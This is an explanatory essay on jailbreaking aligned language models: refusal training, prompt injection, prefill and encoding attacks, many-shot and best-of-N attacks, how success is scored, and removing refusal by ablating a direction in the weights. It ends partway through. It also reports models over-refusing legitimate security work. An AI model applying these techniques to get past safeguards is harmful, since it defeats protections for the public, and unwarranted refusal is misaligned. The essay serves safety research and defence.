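# Jailbreaks of aligned language models, and whether defences that use them are a dual-use concern

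## Aligned models, jailbreaks and dual-use research

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a language model comply with requests its safeguards are meant to block. People use jailbreaks to get help with malware or weapons, but defenders use them too. Developers attack their own models to find weaknesses early. Researchers remove refusals from laboratory copies of models to learn what the models could do if misused. At least one security company now plants text in its customers' networks to stop AI agents (models that act through software tools) that have broken in. Some of this work produces methods that would be just as useful to attackers.

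### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and it absorbs much of what the text contains, including chemistry and network security. This stage isn't designed to teach it to decline requests. The developer then trains it further, on examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that judges prefer, until it follows instructions and declines harmful ones, a behaviour called refusal. The result is called an aligned model.

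This training usually teaches the model to answer safe prompts fully and decline unsafe ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers call this approach brittle because it depends on the prompt's apparent intent rather than the content of the answer. In their example, a hobbyist and a bomb-maker might ask an identically worded question about pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. They propose training the model on the safety of its output instead, so that it helps as far as the safety policy allows. This changes what the model withholds but does not remove the underlying knowledge from the model.

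*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites work by Jain and colleagues that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over capabilities the model still has. The best evidence for this is how little it takes to remove the safety training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Yang and colleagues removed it with roughly one hundred training examples, and Lermen and colleagues removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. A hundred examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry, so a model that can answer chemistry questions after such training must already have had that capability.

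O'Brien and colleagues, whose work is also covered in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, filtered pretraining data to limit what their models could learn about biological threats. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of adversarial training on 300 million tokens of biothreat material. These models are small by present standards, and only someone who controls the whole training process can use filtering. Still, if refusal training had removed any knowledge, it would be hard to explain why a hundred examples can undo it when filtered models withstand so much more training.

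It is less settled why refusal is so easy to overwrite. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) offers one explanation. Models tend to refuse in much the same words whatever the question. The researchers measured this with self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's answers overlap in wording, and found significantly more overlap for harmful instructions than for normal ones. They interpret refusal as a special case in a sparse region of the model's possible outputs, and suggest that this is why models learn it quickly and lose it quickly when trained on something else.

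Researchers can also test directly whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge or merely withholds it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. For each question, the evaluator compares the scores that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest as its answer. Guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. The model doesn't write a response, so a refusal cannot hide a correct choice. The researchers then retrain the model and repeat the test to see whether accuracy recovers, which would mean that the knowledge was only suppressed.

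### The terms, with a harmless example

Suppose a library runs an assistant on an aligned model and has trained it never to reveal how a novel ends. A reader jailbreaks the assistant by asking it to play a character who is gossiping about the last chapter, and it names the murderer. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for this novel, and universal if it works for almost any book in the library.

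In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the developer Anthropic uses the word for a jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, but gives no threshold. Two claims that nobody has found a universal jailbreak may therefore use different definitions of "universal".

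The library might add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads each question and reply and blocks any reply that names the culprit. Developers rely heavily on such classifiers. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, gives Anthropic's own figures for one such system. Of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them.

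Refusal removal changes the model itself rather than the conversation. Someone with a copy of the library's model can train it on a hundred chats that give endings away, after which it will reveal an ending when asked plainly. They can also remove refusals without training, by deleting the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal activations that largely governs whether it refuses.

When a model has several safeguards, people disagree about which ones a prompt must bypass to count as a jailbreak. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from it. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and provide meaningful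 assistance. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "jailbreak", because a prompt can get past a model's refusal without producing anything the stricter safeguards are meant to protect, for example when the information is already public.

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in material it reads as if its user had given them. This differs from jailbreaking, though Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* notes that people often conflate the two. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page of book reviews. The page contains a hidden line telling any AI to recommend a certain bookshop, and the assistant ends its summary with that recommendation. The hidden line didn't have to overcome a refusal, because the assistant had no rule against making the recommendation.

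Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, insisted in a 2024 post that it differs from jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). According to the definition preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. The categories overlap. In their survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy, which excludes injections that merely redirect a permitted task. This rule is sensible and matters for the defences discussed below.

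Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. Willison (2026) describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in which models could not reliably tell their own privileged text from a user's. The attack's success rate varies widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan allowed up to 15 attacks per attempt and compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open Nvidia model.

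### What the attacker has, and what the developer can repair

An attacker is in the weakest position when they have only a chat window. They can type a prompt, read the reply and try again, and can also paste in documents or point the model at a web page.

An API, the interface through which programs use a model, lets the attacker automate all this. FAR.AI's testers built a toolkit that recombined known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. They estimated that an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 across every domain tested. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model on their own data, which gives an attacker more access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*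 reports that Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Thieves might steal the weights of other models. Mia and colleagues call an attacker with access to the model's internals white-box, and one who works only from outside, by chat or API, black-box. A white-box attacker can retrain the model or delete its refusal direction instead of searching for a prompt that jailbreaks it. A safeguard classifier doesn't help, because the attacker can run the model without it.

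How users access a model determines what its developer can do after someone finds a weakness. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities, and the US government applied export controls to the model on June 12 after learning of their report. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities, so it switched the model off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. However, the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. A developer that hosts its model can also monitor how it is used. Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it retains customer data for 30 days partly to study and mitigate jailbreaks.

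The developer can take none of these steps once the weights are on other people's machines. It can publish a better version, but cannot recall the old one or make anybody update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. Fine-tuning on harmless specialist data also often weakens refusal, which can even disappear with no attacker involved. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the refusal direction of the original model into the weights of the fine-tuned one. This helps people who want their model to refuse, but an attacker will not apply it.

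The same published technique can be a temporary problem for a hosted model, which its developer can repair, but a permanent one for an open-weight model. Repair of a hosted model is not certain, however. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that the developers FAR.AI has dealt with listen to findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

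### Dual use and uplift

Something is dual-use if it can be used both to protect and to harm. Most of computer security is dual-use. A defender scans a company's code for flaws to fix them, and an intruder runs the same scan to get in. Anthropic, explaining its classifiers for Fable 5, says that for the riskier tasks, legitimate and harmful cases differ only in context, such as who is doing the work and who authorised it. Models often lack this information. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, and found that aligned models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained attack-related terms.

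We therefore learn very little about whether a method is dangerous from knowing that it is dual-use. We also need to know its uplift, which is how much it adds to what someone could already do. Suppose an attacker has a probability *p*₀ of succeeding with existing tools, and *p*₁ after reading a paper. The paper's uplift for that attacker is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Uplift can be close to zero even when *p*₁ is high, if the attacker would have succeeded anyway, and it will differ between a novice and an expert.

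The uplift from a jailbreak also changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar moving baseline in the rating framework it released in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak that does no better than existing models and tools scores zero for capability gain.

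### Three ways to defend with these techniques

Defenders can weaken refusal in a copy of a model they control. This includes red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, and removing refusal in the laboratory. For example, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is software that strips the safeguards from open-weight models so that evaluators can measure the dangerous capabilities underneath. An evaluator who tested only the model with its safeguards intact would learn how well it refuses, but little about the capabilities an attacker could get from it with a day's work.

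A defender can also use prompt injection to hijack an AI agent that is carrying out a cyberattack. The agent reads files and web pages during the attack, so the defender can leave instructions on the network where the agent will find them, for example directing it to a decoy server. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites two papers by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, from 2024 and 2025, on countering attackers that use language models.

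The defender can also make the hostile agent refuse, which is nearly the reverse of a jailbreak. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short texts on forbidden topics, hidden in decoy credentials, that trigger the safety mechanisms of the attacker's model. Across five models, these texts cut the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access from 57% to 5%.

Only work on the defender's own copy produces a prompt, an altered model or a procedure for altering one that weakens refusal. A planted instruction redirects an agent without weakening its refusals, at least if it stays within the limit that Mia and colleagues describe. A context bomb works only if the agent's refusals still work. It would presumably not stop an attacker who had first removed them, though Tracebit has not yet tested models altered in this way.

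Planted text can still do harm. Tracebit took the idea from malware authors, who had already hidden text in their code to make AI analysis tools call it benign or refuse to examine it, and Tracebit has published its own strings for anyone to use. Someone could use such text to blind or stall a legitimate AI system, which is a real harm but a different one from teaching a model to help with weapons.

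The common names for these practices don't distinguish them clearly. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) uses the term "defensive prompt injection", and the discussion at Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) uses a similar name for the same technique. People also use "defences that use jailbreaks" for all three practices, although two of them need not jailbreak anything. Whichever practice is meant, the question is whether making or publishing such a defence also helps attackers, and if so, how much.

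## How prompts get past refusal training

How useful a published attack is depends partly on what it exploits. A developer can train its model to resist a particular wording, but if the weakness comes from how developers generally build models, people will keep finding new wordings. Most research on why jailbreaks work starts from two causes that three Berkeley researchers proposed in 2023.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

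Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a reader tells the library assistant to begin its reply with a promise to help, and then to name the murderer. Training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the promise. It then has to continue from that promise, and in its training text, people who have just promised to help seldom refuse in the next sentence.

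Wei and colleagues checked this account by changing one detail at a time. They took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 3% of the prompts when they asked plainly, and 22% when they told it to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. When they replaced that phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. Another attack, which forbade words common in refusals, succeeded on 25% of the prompts, but on none when they reversed its rules. The sample is small (22% is seven prompts), but similar instructions with different content had very little effect, which suggests that the attacks worked because of their content.

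The second cause is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Pretraining teaches a model to read many languages, formats and codes. Refusal training uses far less data and probably includes few requests in strange forms, so the model may understand such a request without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues wrote their prompts in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and asked for answers in the same form. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%. OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the requests.

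Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem by themselves. New abilities give attackers new ways to write a request, unless developers widen the safety training to match. Competing objectives don't depend on model size. The training method behind GPT-4 included a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so it traded safety against fluent continuation from the start. They also argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 will pass a harmful request written in it.

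Training against known attacks helped only against attacks of the same kind. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless question framed as role-play. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of 28 attacks worked on it, and GPT-4 did no better. The strongest attacks combined several simple ones, and the best of these succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks which fail separately can succeed together because the safety training didn't cover the combination.

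The models in the 2023 experiments are now outdated. Mia and colleagues, whose survey classifies 116 attacks, find that newer models often resist plainly harmful requests better than earlier ones did, but that this doesn't make them robust against carefully constructed prompts. Their own experiments used two small open models, so the results provide little evidence about the best hosted models.

The two causes are plausible but hard to test. Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of the models they attacked, and researchers can attribute almost any successful prompt to one cause or the other after the fact. A 2024 study made a more specific claim that can be checked token by token.

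### Refusal in the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even the base version, which has had no safety training, usually continues to refuse once its answer begins with a refusal. When the researchers wrote a short refusal at the start of its answers, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%.

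They also measured how much the aligned and base models' next-token predictions differed at each position in harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A short calculation shows why this is a problem. Let *x* be a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer and *h*₁ its first token. Then

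P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can make the product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model then looks safe until someone supplies *h*₁.

Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with a harmful sentence and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, judges score the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the judges almost never see one that opens differently.

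An attacker can supply *h*₁ directly by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and some hosted services have allowed it. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 42% of their test set with five prefilled tokens, and on 57% with forty.

Newer models are no better protected against prefill attacks. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models, using 179 requests that mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five versions of each kind and counted a success if two automated judges both rated the response to any version as strong, actionable help. For most of the large recent models, the best single kind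 succeeded on between 74% and just over 90% of requests. When they allowed all 23 kinds, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model and was 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

Part of the success of prefill attacks comes from repeated attempts. As a control, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Prefilling added little for that model, but it accounted for almost all of the attack's success on Kimi-K2-Thinking, which refused nearly everything without a prefill.

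A jailbroken model can answer a harmful request even when its internal activations still distinguish that request from harmless ones. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognise harmful requests. On a small Qwen model, a prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The probe's average score was 0.975 for the requests that the model now answered, 0.966 for those it refused, and 0.055 for harmless ones. Kwon points out that this result was partly inevitable, because the model processes the request before the prefilled words, so those words cannot change how it reads the request.

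Kwon ran a more informative test of where refusal fails, adding the internal signal for harm back into the model at different points in a stretch covering the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens. Restoring the signal over the first half of this stretch brought refusal back to 42%, about as much as restoring it over the whole stretch. Restoring it over the second half brought refusal to only 6%, even at double strength, and restoring it at the opening position alone brought refusal to 9%. Refusal therefore seems to depend on roughly the first dozen tokens together rather than on the first one alone, which refines Qi and colleagues' account.

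Kwon then examined a base model with no safety training. When he blocked attention from the early part of its answer to the prefilled words, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The prefill had the same effect on a model with no refusal training to defeat, so most of its effect must be ordinary continuation of text. Kwon, an independent researcher, did most of this work on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the base-model result held at 7 billion.

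Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, reach a similar conclusion from a different attack, in which a short phrase inviting the model to continue works much better after the user's message than inside it. They looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) responsible for this. Switching off some heads made the attack succeed more often, and switching off others made it succeed less often. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, multiplying the output of three heads from the first group by five cut the attack's success rate on one benchmark from 16% to 4%. Doing the same to three heads from the second group raised it from 16% to 64%.

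This is fairly direct evidence for competing objectives, because the researchers could strengthen either objective separately. However, they stopped each answer after 32 tokens, so they measured whether the model began to comply, not whether it gave useful help. The two studies also differ on how localised refusal is within a model. Deng and colleagues shifted behaviour with a few attention heads, whereas Kwon found no single component that controlled refusal cleanly. The studies used different attacks and models, and neither tested a large, recent model.

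Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. After this training, prefilling five tokens worked on 3% of requests, down from 42%, and the model stayed almost as useful on ordinary tasks. Automated prompt search, described below, still worked on 18%, down from 37%. Shallow refusal therefore seems to account for nearly all the success of prefilling on that model but only about half the success of search.

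Later methods act further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents safety training in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal recognition of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer grows longer, which gives such methods something to build on. This recognition shows up mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, so the model can apparently recognise the harm in its own answer without stopping.

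### The main families of attack

*Reframing* changes who is asking or why, while requesting the same information. The attacker may invent a story, a profession or a research purpose. This exploits competing objectives, since the model has learned to play along with stories and to help researchers.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, measured how much ordinary persuasion increases compliance. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, and paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Appeals to authority, such as attributing the question to a famous scientist instead of a stranger, raised it from 25% to 35% overall. These models write out their reasoning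 before answering, and that reasoning sometimes mentioned the user's flattery, but the effect remained.

The starting figure of 35% depends on which substances Meincke and colleagues chose. They picked ones for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because wording could make a visible difference only in those cases. Their result shows that wording affects borderline decisions, but not that flattery will get a model to help with a nerve agent.

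*Unfamiliar encodings and languages* exploit mismatched generalisation. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect by keeping the meaning of harmful instructions the same while putting them into a cipher, asking for answers in Welsh or Tamil, or spreading the text over images. They found that the safety of the models' responses varied with these changes. Welsh makes up 0.012% of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use widely for pretraining, compared with 43% for English, but that is evidently enough for a model to answer in Welsh. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.

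Based on this diagnosis, they also propose having the model rewrite the input as a plain English instruction before answering, then decide whether to respond to that instruction. This made the tested models refuse significantly more harmful inputs without refusing more harmless ones. Rewriting can't help with reframing, where the misleading part is already in plain English.

*Gradual pressure* spreads the attack over several turns. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, commitment had the largest effect. The user first asked about a related, easier substance, then asked about the target after the model had answered. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%. One explanation is that the earlier answer works like a long prefill, making further compliance the natural continuation of the conversation. Other attacks divide a harmful request into parts that look innocent separately. Mia and colleagues describe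 one that gives the model the parts in turn and has it reassemble them. They also describe an attack that puts a long stretch of harmless reasoning before the request to weaken refusal. Broomfield and colleagues found that merely splitting the same text across turns changed how safely models responded.

*Many examples in the context* work in a similar way but within one message. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question last. Language models are good at continuing patterns in their context, and here the pattern is compliance. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried this with only a few examples, and it worked on 53% of their prompts with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Models can now read far longer prompts, so attackers have room for hundreds of examples. Developers cannot simply train away the ability to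 learn from examples in a prompt, because users rely on it when they show a model a few samples of what they want.

*Automated search* leaves the wording to a program. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. It looks for a string *s* to add to the request *x* that makes

P(*a* | *x*, *s*)

as large as possible, where *a* is an opening that agrees to help. The objective says nothing about the harmful content itself. Qi and colleagues explain why it works anyway: if refusal lies mostly in the opening words, a prompt that secures an agreeable opening has done most of the job. It is also much easier to optimise for a few fixed words than for a complete answer that the attacker doesn't have.

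Strings found on one model often worked on others, including hosted models whose internals the attackers could not see. Why they transfer is less certain. Qi and colleagues found the same concentration on opening tokens in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and developers train on similar text with similar methods. Strings that exploit this shared weakness should transfer better than strings that exploit a quirk of one model, but Qi and colleagues did not test this. Other search methods use a second language model to propose prompts, read the replies and revise. Mia and colleagues list high cost and poor transfer to strongly aligned models among these attacks' common limitations.

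### Repeated sampling

A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next. If each independent try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Shallow refusal makes this easier, because only the first few sampled tokens have to depart from a refusal. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 55% of requests by sampling repeatedly under varied settings. After the training that deepened refusal, the rate fell to 11%.

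In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made a small random change to the prompt at each try, for example to its capitalisation. If every request had the same chance *p* of being answered on each try, the share still unanswered after *N* tries would be (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. Hughes and colleagues reported a slower, power-law decline, in which each doubling of the number of tries removes roughly the same fraction of the requests still unanswered.

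Differences in difficulty between requests can be enough to make the overall success rate rise more slowly with repeated tries. Suppose half the requests have a 1.9% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average is 1%, but after 100 tries only about 47% of requests have succeeded, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance. After 1,000 tries, the figures are about 82% and almost 100%. The easy requests succeed early, and the attacker spends the remaining tries on the hard ones.

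Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, built a physical model on this idea. It compares a jailbreak to a particle that crosses a barrier through random thermal motion. Each request *b* has an effective barrier *E*_b, and a try succeeds with average probability *p*_b = e^(−*E*_b). The expected success rate is then

ASR(*N*) = average over requests of [1 − (1 − *p*_b)^*N*].

Biroli found that the barriers roughly follow a normal distribution across requests. This produces a curve that resembles a power law over a limited range, but its exponent drifts upwards as *N* grows. Other researchers had reported that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate. Biroli attributes this to finite test sets, where the hardest request determines the rest of the curve once only a few are left.

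The statistical model uses five fitted numbers for each language model. From up to 100 variations of each prompt, it predicted success rates at 10,000 variations. It also worked on new prompts and with a second automated judge. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider cannot do. But random changes to characters in the prompt followed the same pattern. If the result extends to larger models, a developer could use a small test to estimate the effect of a very persistent attacker. The result doesn't cover automated search, in which each try builds on the previous ones.

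A developer that reports only how often a jailbreak succeeds on a single try will understate the risk from anyone who can try many times. Two studies that allow different numbers of tries cannot be compared unless both report how many they allowed.

### How success is scored

Each of these percentages also depends on how a person or program decides whether an attack has succeeded. Early studies counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. This is easy to do, but it counts answers that comply without giving any useful information. If the library assistant replies "Of course!" and then names a character who isn't in the book, the reader has got past its refusal without learning anything. Kwon also detected refusals by their phrases, but then checked the content of the answers and found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent and harmful.

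StrongREJECT, a scoring method from Souly and colleagues (2024), addresses empty compliance. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), a language model first checks whether the answer is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other answer for how specific and convincing it is, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. A convincing answer can still be wrong, and a jailbreak may itself make a model's answers worse.

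Researchers still have to choose the score at which an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Broomfield and colleagues use StrongREJECT and count any score above zero, in any of several runs, as a success. Struppek and colleagues use two other judges and require at least 0.8 from both. A vague answer with one useful hint could therefore count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second. Meincke and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by sorting responses into refusals, partial answers that leave out key quantities or temperatures, and full answers. They also used a language model to rate responses, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at about 0.73.

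Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set, JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench, a classifier trained for the purpose, agreed 88.3% of the time. Judges that relied on a single overall verdict did worse.

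The second set was harder. It contained 330 answers, none of them an outright refusal, and human labellers counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, was right on 85.5% of these answers, but a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right on 78%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. The total of 85 is fairly close to the true 73 because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. With a different attack they might not, and a paper could then report progress that was due to its judge's errors.

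JADES also did best on the second set, with 95.2%. The same researchers built JADES and the first set, which might have favoured it there, so its result on the second set is more persuasive. Both sets are in English and come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

Mia and colleagues found that a defence could block an agent's unsafe final response after the agent's planning, memory or tool use had already become unsafe. A judge that reads only the final answer would record such an attack as a failure, even if the agent had already carried out the harmful action.

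## How refusal is removed from a model's weights

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals without searching for a jailbreak prompt, either by deleting the model's refusal direction or by training the model a little further. Neither method takes much money or data, and people have already shared thousands of altered models.

### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which every layer adjusts. The list is a vector, so it has a direction, and researchers have found that particular directions often correspond to concepts such as sentiment or truth. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that governs refusal.

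They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this at many places in the model and kept the difference that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests. Scaled to length 1, this is the refusal direction *r*. To remove it from an activation *x*, they subtract the part of *x* that lies along *r*:

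*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*.

To get the dot product *r* · *x*, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add the results.

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages were (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8). If a request's activation is (4, 2), its dot product with *r* is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. Subtracting 4*r*, which is (2.4, 3.2), leaves (1.6, −1.2). The dot product of this new vector with *r* is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so it has no component along *r*.

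Doing the same to the two averages suggests why the model stops refusing. Both become (0.8, −0.6), so later layers receive the same activation for the average harmful request as for the average harmless one. Losing one of two dimensions, as in this example, would ruin a model, but real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the model keeps everything that doesn't lie along *r*.

Arditi and colleagues also ran the opposite test, adding the difference to the activations of harmless requests. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (2, 1) gives the harmful average. The real models then refused harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two tests showed that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for these models to refuse.

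An attacker can make the subtraction once, in the weights, instead of repeating it every time the model runs. This edit stops every part of the model from writing anything along *r*, and Arditi and colleagues show that the two procedures are equivalent. The altered model then runs like any other. People who share such models call this technique abliteration.

The tests covered 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced their refusals. On a second set of 159 requests, the attack success rate for Alibaba's Qwen 72B rose from 8.5% to 78%. For Llama-2 70B, the rate after the direction was removed was 4.4% with its system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer places before each conversation, and 62.9% without it. The higher figure is the relevant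 one, because anyone who has the weights can leave the system prompt out.

The altered models were almost as capable as before. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 91.2%. Scores consistently fell on only one test, TruthfulQA, where Llama-3 70B lost 2.3 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

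Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model with their method costs less than $5 in computing, compared with up to $200 for Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuning. The cheaper method also needs only harmful requests, without examples of harmful answers. Still, they judged that publishing it made refusal only marginally easier to remove, because fine-tuning could already do so.

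The refusal direction also helps explain some prompt attacks. Arditi and colleagues took one string found by automated search and added it to harmful requests given to a small Qwen model. This reduced the refusal direction in the model's activations to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had no such effect. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added string. The experiment covered only one string on one model, so other attacks may work differently.

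It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect on refusal, but acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger instead. Kwon's prefilling results suggest that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse, which would make harm and refusal separate signals.

### Several directions instead of one

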